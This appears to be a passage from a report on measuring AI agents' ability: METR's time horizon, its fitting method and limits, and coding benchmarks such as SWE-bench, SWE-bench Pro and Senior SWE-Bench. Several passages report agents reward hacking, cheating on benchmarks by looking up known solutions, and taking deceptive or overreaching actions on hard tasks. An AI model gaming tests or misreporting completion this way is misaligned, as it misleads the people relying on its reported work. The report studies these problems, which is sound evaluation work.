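METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also suggests that the simple half-life model overestimates success on short tasks. It found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%, while the model predicts about three times. The revised figures also depend on the choice of curve. Another standard curve fits the data slightly better than the k = 0.6 curve, and Ord notes that it makes the 99% length 20 times longer. He calls lengths at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

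A declining curve may not reflect what happens during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half 64 hours. Average success is then 45% on 16-hour tasks and 36% on 32-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would have fallen from 45% to 20%. The failure rate seems to fall, although it never changes within any task. Real tasks do differ this much in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

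Zhao also tested whether a model does the first part of a long task as well as it does the same steps in a short task. A small open model worked through chains of 24 or 48 simple arithmetic steps. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions seemed to cause most of the difference. A second model showed a larger drop. These were not agent tasks, but if the same thing happens in agents' work, an agent is more likely to make a mistake in the first part of a long job than in the same work done as a short job.

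The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. The half-life model predicts roughly 15 times as many failures on the longer tasks.

The compounding and half-life models still help explain why a high success rate on small steps can go with a low success rate on whole jobs. They give a reasonable first guess for tasks near the half-life, but they are a poor guide to how short a task must be before nobody needs to check it.

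### Splitting and bundling

Any count of jobs depends on how the work is divided. In the first example, splitting each of the two 15-minute pull requests into four would give the agent eight unaided completions out of 16, raising its score from 20% to 50% with no change in the work. The time-weighted share would stay at 1.5%, which is the main reason to prefer it.

Splitting a job into smaller pull requests can still inflate the time-weighted share if it separates the part that a person corrected from the rest. Suppose the team submits each four-hour job as four one-hour pull requests, and all the human lines in each job fall in one of the four. The agent now completes 26 of 34 pull requests unaided, and its time-weighted share rises from 1.5% to 75%. If the team instead bundles all ten original pull requests into a single release, both measures fall to zero. An advantage of counting lines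 is that the agent's share of the code stays at 95% in every case.

The half-life model shows the same effect without any human corrections. An agent with a 16-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour job. If the job is split into sixteen one-hour tasks, the agent should complete about 96% of them, although its chance of completing all sixteen is still 50%. Its success rate therefore depends on whether the same work is counted as one task or sixteen.

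Splitting can also make the work easier. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the level of the short task. But the new task began from the correct answer to step 24, which somebody or something had to supply. If a person divides the job, checks the pieces and fits them together, a count of the pieces leaves out that part of the job.

An error that affects every human-time estimate equally cancels out of the time-weighted share, but uneven errors do not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move METR's results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If only the four-hour estimates in the first example were wrong by that much, the time-weighted share would lie between 0.7% and 3.5%. This range is wide in relative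 terms, but even its upper end is small, so the conclusion would be the same.

The choice of units can distort the figures far more, so it needs a rule. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. By that rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be one long task when each fix reveals the next problem. A company can apply the same rule when someone requests the work, setting the units before the agent starts so that nobody can improve the figures later by splitting the finished work into smaller pieces.

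## Task length as a measure: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure that accounts for the size of the jobs an agent finishes. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Nobody helps the agent during a test. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and changed its set of tasks in January and November 2026.

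### From tasks to a curve

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password, take a person a few seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain.

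METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, brought the total to 228 tasks. METR also repaired or dropped tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and tasks that invited reward hacking (satisfying the scoring rule without doing the intended job).

To measure each task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people have about five years' experience on average and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR lacks enough valid timings, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 rely on such estimates.

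METR then connects a model to its tools and makes adjustments on a small, separate set of tasks. In the real test, the model attempts each task six times independently, down from about eight in the original paper. A program scores each result, and METR turns partial scores into a pass or a fail by comparing them with a human standard. Software and staff search the runs for reward hacking, several reviewers check the suspicious ones, and METR changes the scores where necessary. METR says the process takes at least a week or two per model.

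The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails:

p = logistic(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. It gives less weight to tasks from a large family of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so that the family doesn't dominate the result.

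### GPT-5's curve

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Both follow from the formula. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the logistic function of zero is 50%, whatever the value of β. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β(log h − log t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Rearranging gives:

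80% horizon = h × e^(−1.386 ÷ β)

With h at 137 minutes and β at 0.815, the value that METR's two figures imply, the answer is 137 ÷ 5.48, or 25 minutes. The same curve gives a chance of success for any other length:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The half-life model would put the 80% length at 44 minutes, because it has nothing like β to adjust.

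When METR's curve gives a model a 50% chance of success, the model usually either succeeds on every run of a given task or fails on every run. Near GPT-5's horizon, the agent had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, when METR's curve would predict about 60%.

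A horizon therefore mainly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and luck plays a smaller part. For someone delegating work, this means that an agent that has completed a kind of task several times will probably do so again, but another attempt is unlikely to help if the agent has already failed several times.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

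A two-hour time horizon applies only to certain kinds of work. METR doesn't count a thousand short problems as one long task, and the same rule excludes jobs such as finding one fact in ten million words, because many readers could split the text between them.

METR's tasks need little background knowledge, come from a few technical fields and have clear tests of success. Most jobs aren't like that, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do somebody's eight-hour working day. METR itself rejects that reading, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people post the chart widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

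### The trend

In the original paper, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, a model from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 3.4-fold in a year, compared with 6.9-fold for a doubling time of 131 days and about 17-fold for 89 days.

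Version 1.1 shows faster growth since 2023 because of its new tasks, not because of new models. With the old tasks, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the trend between them. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error, but doubling time clearly depends on the tasks as well as the models.

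Epoch AI also finds acceleration on three measures of AI progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused their training on both fields, where software can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

### The latest measurements

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
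| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row, for Opus 4.6, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the other rows come from METR's January release. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

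METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February calls the version 1.1 tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents already completed most of them. A test with few failures left can't distinguish a strong agent from a much stronger one. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

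METR responded by building longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

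A working week is far above 16 hours, but the warning was about the old tasks, so it doesn't discredit the new figure. The new figure's reliability depends on how accurately the lengths of the new tasks are known. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR estimated those lengths. According to the second half of the update's title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

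### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew large conclusions from very little data. By its count, METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, and at none that took two to four. Fitting one curve to both results gave the model a horizon of 59 minutes, although it did better than 50% on tasks of one to two hours.

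METR has conceded much of this. In version 1.1, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That brought the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between models hardly change. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026 and allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR's better contractors tended to take the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong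 as well.

In a January note on the limits of the time horizon measure, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Whose time?

The people METR times have never seen the task or its surroundings before, while most professionals work on projects they know well. To see how much this matters, METR gave five real issues from one of its own codebases to both its contractors and the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and submitted work that wasn't ready to merge.

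The agents' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. On that basis, GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's work. Five small issues are weak evidence for this conversion, and the ratio may differ on tasks long enough for a newcomer to learn the codebase.

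METR's method may also underestimate time horizons. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR's task times come only from people who succeeded. On long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the people who finished were probably quicker than those who gave up would have been. METR accepts that this makes tasks look shorter and may understate what agents can do. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

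METR also calculated a horizon for its contractors, using the same method as for the models. It was about 90 minutes, although contractors could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to easier tasks. But a person with a 90-minute horizon on this test can still hold a job, which is a good reason not to compare horizons with the length of a working day.

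### Clean tasks with automatic scoring

The original set includes only tasks that a program can score, which excludes most work that depends on taste or judgement. The tasks also involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment doesn't change between the agent's actions.

To test whether tidy tasks overstate agents' abilities, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and changing conditions. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest problems, but it's not conclusive, because a program scored even the messiest tasks. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

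The November update included some tasks without an automatic check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the proposed tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found the same divide in how AI companies use agents internally. When progress was easy to verify, such as when recreating an existing program, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement. METR also found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Checks for reward hacking therefore matter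 most for long tasks, where METR has the fewest successes as evidence.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the harshest comparison, between METR's time horizons and figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. He calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

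Naam derived these horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion adds uncertainty. METR's own results also suggest there would be some gap, since a 5-to-18-fold difference between newcomers and maintainers could account for a large part of it. Still, his comparison is a fair warning against treating a horizon as a forecast of what agents will finish in an office.

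### Curves and thresholds

As agents complete more of the tasks, estimates of their time horizons depend more on the choice of statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. METR (2026) used this as an example of the growing sensitivity to method.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. One possible reason is overhead. METR staff watched recordings of people working on 5-to-15-minute tasks and saw that reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer took between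 a quarter and three quarters of the time.

When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, the estimates changed substantially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases beyond METR's margins of error. They also plotted each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and the rescaled chart matched METR's almost exactly. The rise in ability is therefore well supported, but the minutes and hours on the axis are less certain. They add that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

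Many people object to the 50% threshold because few employers would accept a tool that fails half the time. The threshold has a large effect on the length of the horizon, as GPT-5's two horizons show, but almost no effect on the trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, though it expects them to follow a similar trend. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in 50 were impossible because of a mistake in its scoring, a perfect agent would score 98% and never reach the 99% threshold.

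### Differences between fields

Horizons in other fields can be longer or shorter by orders of magnitude. According to METR's January note, they are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. The note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

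The measure may not work at all in some fields. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in tasks about understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian report that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR wrote in its note that it had no explanation. When length hardly affects success, β is close to zero and the curve is nearly flat, so the point where it crosses 50% gives very little information.

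### What length adds to a success rate

A plain success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks in the test. With the curve calculated above, GPT-5 would score 62% on a test with nine one-hour tasks for every eight-hour one, and 30% on a test with the opposite mix, but its horizon would be the same in both cases. Using human time as a common scale also lets METR put models as different as GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one chart, even though any single test would be too hard for GPT-2 or too easy for Claude Opus 4.6.

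Task length also captures a weakness that tests of knowledge miss. In its original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR argued that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

A time horizon doesn't measure the share of real work that people delegate to AI. It specifies the unit of work, the completion criterion and the amount of help allowed, which is none, but it covers only METR's list of tasks, and no company's workload looks like that list. On GPT-5's curve, an office whose jobs all take one hour could expect the agent to complete 66% of them unaided, and an office whose jobs all take eight hours could expect 26%. These figures assume that the jobs resemble METR's tasks and that somebody writes complete instructions for each one.

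People also choose which jobs to delegate. An office might give the agent only a tenth of its one-hour jobs because checking the results takes too long. Or it might give the agent every eight-hour job, despite a 26% chance of success, if a failed attempt costs little and produces work worth correcting.

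## Coding benchmarks: passing tests and being fit to merge

Coding benchmarks also score agents automatically, but most of their tasks come from work that programmers have already finished on real software. The agent gets the original bug report or feature request, and it succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with the programmers' solution. SWE-bench is the best known, and its successors became a standard part of new model announcements.

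### How a SWE-bench item works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix, and dropped the candidate if the software wouldn't install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items.

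For each item, the agent sees the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the human fix or the tests. It submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, and a program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue.
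- The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else.

An item counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of items resolved.

One item comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such jobs, along with the files the human fix had changed. The model edited the right function but wrote it as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checked the setting first. The model's version failed one of the hidden tests, which generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text, so the item counted as unresolved.

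The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items. It read a selection of files and wrote its patch in one go without running any code, so it was not working as an agent.

### Unfair tests and SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI, which used the benchmark to judge how autonomously its models could work, found that some of the remaining tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing the fix. The issue did not mention this warning.

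For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers screened 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three people labelled each item, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. They objected to the issue description in 38.3% of cases and to the tests in 61.1%, and removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI chose the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. Some of the rise is because Verified has a larger share of easy items, but agents also did better on items of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

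By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found serious faults, mostly of two kinds, in 59.4% of the items.

In 35.5% of the 138 items, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution didn't need. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such items but missed this one. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad, checking for work that wasn't part of the issue. In one case, the human pull request had fixed three bugs in the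 mathematics library SymPy, but the agent's instructions described only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the issue for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and urged other companies to do the same.

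Scores continued to rise. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, or about 22 failures in 500 items. OpenAI's reviewers considered 59.4% of 138 items, or about 82, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, so the model must have passed at least about 60 of them. Good guesses about what a project's developers would want could explain some of these passes, but memory seems more likely when a test needs an exact name.

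Epoch AI earlier viewed SWE-bench Verified more favourably, estimating that 5–10% of its items were problematic. Its directory entry for the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro and its successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 problems from 41 codebases. To avoid contamination, they used public code only if its licence required adapted versions to stay open, which they expected to discourage AI companies from training on it. They also bought private code from start-ups. The human fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed. To avoid unfair failures, the team added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the function names the tests expect.

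When Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, published its first results, the best model scored 23.3% on the public problems, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In the paper by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 41.8% on the public problems and 15.7% on the private ones. The private code may be harder, but less contamination could also account for part of the difference.

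The best public score on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited the benchmark's 731 public problems and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some problems had misleading instructions. Some had tests that required a particular implementation or checked for behavior the instructions didn't mention, and others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

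Newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults. DeepSWE uses new tasks and tests written by people for real codebases instead of copying past fixes. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 had the top score, 70%, in June 2026. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks. Agents generated and read an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, yet the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

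Two others, FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench, also grade the quality of the code. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* publishes one score for correct behaviour and another for solutions that also pass quality checks. The table compares its leading scores in late November 2026 with those on the older benchmarks. The SWE-bench Pro figures come from two pages by the software vendor Morph, *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) and *AI coding benchmarks 2026* (2026).

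| Benchmark | What counts as success | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing hidden tests | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June) |
| SWE-bench Pro, collected from developers' reports | Passing hidden tests | 89.9% (Claude Opus 5.5, November) |
| SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's public ranking | Passing hidden tests | 61.5% (Muse Spark 1.1, November) |
| SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's private code | Passing hidden tests | 51.5% (Muse Spark 1.1, September) |
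| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Correct behaviour | 62.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Senior SWE-Bench, "tasteful" | Correct behaviour and acceptable quality | 39.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The highest Pro score belongs to a different model from the other two. It also comes from outside Scale AI's tests, which run every model with the same scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools). GPT-4's score on an easier subset of the original SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

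### METR's 2025 study: none ready to merge

A patch that passes the tests may still need work before anyone would accept it. In August 2025, METR measured how much work, using 18 issues from two large open-source projects: 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The human developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, 1.3 hours on average.

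The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple scaffold. METR prepared a working copy of the software for each issue and hid the tests the human developers had written. It told the agent to solve the issue, test its solution and run the project's formatting checks.

The agent passed all the hidden tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 runs by hand, each on a different issue. None produced a result that a project could merge without substantial extra work, although four had passed all the hidden tests.

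| Problem found by reviewers | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or type labels | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The problems outside core functionality were about as common in the runs that passed as in those that failed. Four runs are very few, but they show no sign that an agent that gets the behaviour right also avoids the other problems.

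In one case the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji into its component characters. The human developers had written 26 tests for it, and the agent's function behaved correctly. But its code was longer than the human version, repeated work that an existing library function already did, and included unnecessary checks. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

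METR estimated that repairs would take an average of 42 minutes across all 15 runs and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the 1.3 hours the issues had originally taken. These are rough estimates by people who had not written the original fixes. If they are about right, the agent did a good part of the work, though it completed nothing unaided. It may have saved less labour than that, because somebody has to read and understand a draft before repairing it. In the METR trial that supplied these issues, developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

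Both projects have unusually strict standards, so the same patches might have been acceptable elsewhere. METR also made little effort to improve the agent's performance, and thought better instructions might close some of the gap. The model is now old, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current agents.

### METR's 2026 study: maintainers as judges

In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

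The maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written. METR had mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

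This is a much better result for the agents than in 2025, when METR judged none of the test-passing patches ready to merge. But the studies are hard to compare. The 2026 jobs were far smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, against more than 500 in 2025. METR also asked the maintainers in 2026 to ignore missing tests, and all four test-passing runs in 2025 had lacked adequate tests.

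METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to 8 minutes when maintainers instead of automatic tests judged the work. Both estimates are imprecise because the tasks covered only a narrow range of lengths, but the difference is large.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, who could account for the difference as much as the project. The gap seemed to be widening by almost ten points a year, but that trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

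Newer models still score much lower when code quality is also graded. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 produced correct behaviour in 61.8% of runs and also passed every quality check in 39.3%, so more than a third of its correct solutions failed at least one quality check. Two AI models judge quality by comparing each solution with an expert's. Snorkel AI calibrated these judges against human reviewers, but their verdicts are not maintainers' decisions.

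In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write the acceptance criteria. Each task took more than 40 hours of work. When the benchmark launched in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. That score is out of date because the benchmark has since moved to version 2.0 (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition, which runs FrontierCode, sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

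Some of FrontierCode's criteria are debatable. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, it used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of those warnings. A maintainer could reasonably reject the patch for this reason, though another might merge it and fix the problem later.

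### False completions

An agent can also meet a completion criterion without having done the job, sometimes because the tests are weak. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that were supposed to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower, even though maintainers had approved them.

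FrontierCode has a simple defence against empty tests. It runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they have to fail.

Reward hacking is the other main cause. Benchmarks built from public projects are vulnerable because the answer is often online. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human developers' solution on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those runs.

*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a run in which the model recognised its task as a change already made to the photo-storage program Immich, then proposed checking for network access so that it could look at the real solution. An AI agent that checked the runs, guided by examples people had picked, found signs that Fable 5 had identified its task as part of a benchmark in 49% of its runs, against 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Such signs don't necessarily indicate cheating;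 GPT-5.5, for instance, mentioned hidden tests only when choosing names likely to work with them. But on 12 of the 100 tasks, at least one agent had successfully cheated. Snorkel AI removed those tasks from its default ranking and restricted agents to a list of approved websites.

*SWE-Marathon* reports attempts to exploit the scoring or the test environment in 13.8% of runs. The benchmark had checks designed to block such shortcuts, so the attempts will have succeeded in a smaller share of runs.

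A copied solution may be excellent code that a maintainer would have no reason to object to. It is a false completion only because it doesn't show whether the agent can do new work, which has no published answer to copy.

### The case for automatic scoring

Human judgement is slow and expensive. Running o3 64 times on each of the 500 items in Verified produces 32,000 attempts, and no group of maintainers would review that many patches. Tests can score them all, and researchers can run the same tests on later models.

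Human reviewers also disagree with each other. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over small matters of taste. Standards may also have changed since the original merges.

AI judges are cheaper than maintainers, but their scores can be unstable too. GPT-5.5's quality score on Senior SWE-Bench rose from 15.9% in July to 29.5% in November, while its score for correct behaviour fell from 56.8% to 52.6%. Different model settings may explain some of the change, but the quality score moved much more than the score for correct behaviour.

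When tests are fair, failing them is good evidence that a job is unfinished. All 11 failing runs that METR reviewed in 2025 had faults in their core functionality. In the 2026 study, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. OpenAI found far more unfair tests, but it examined items that its model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up.

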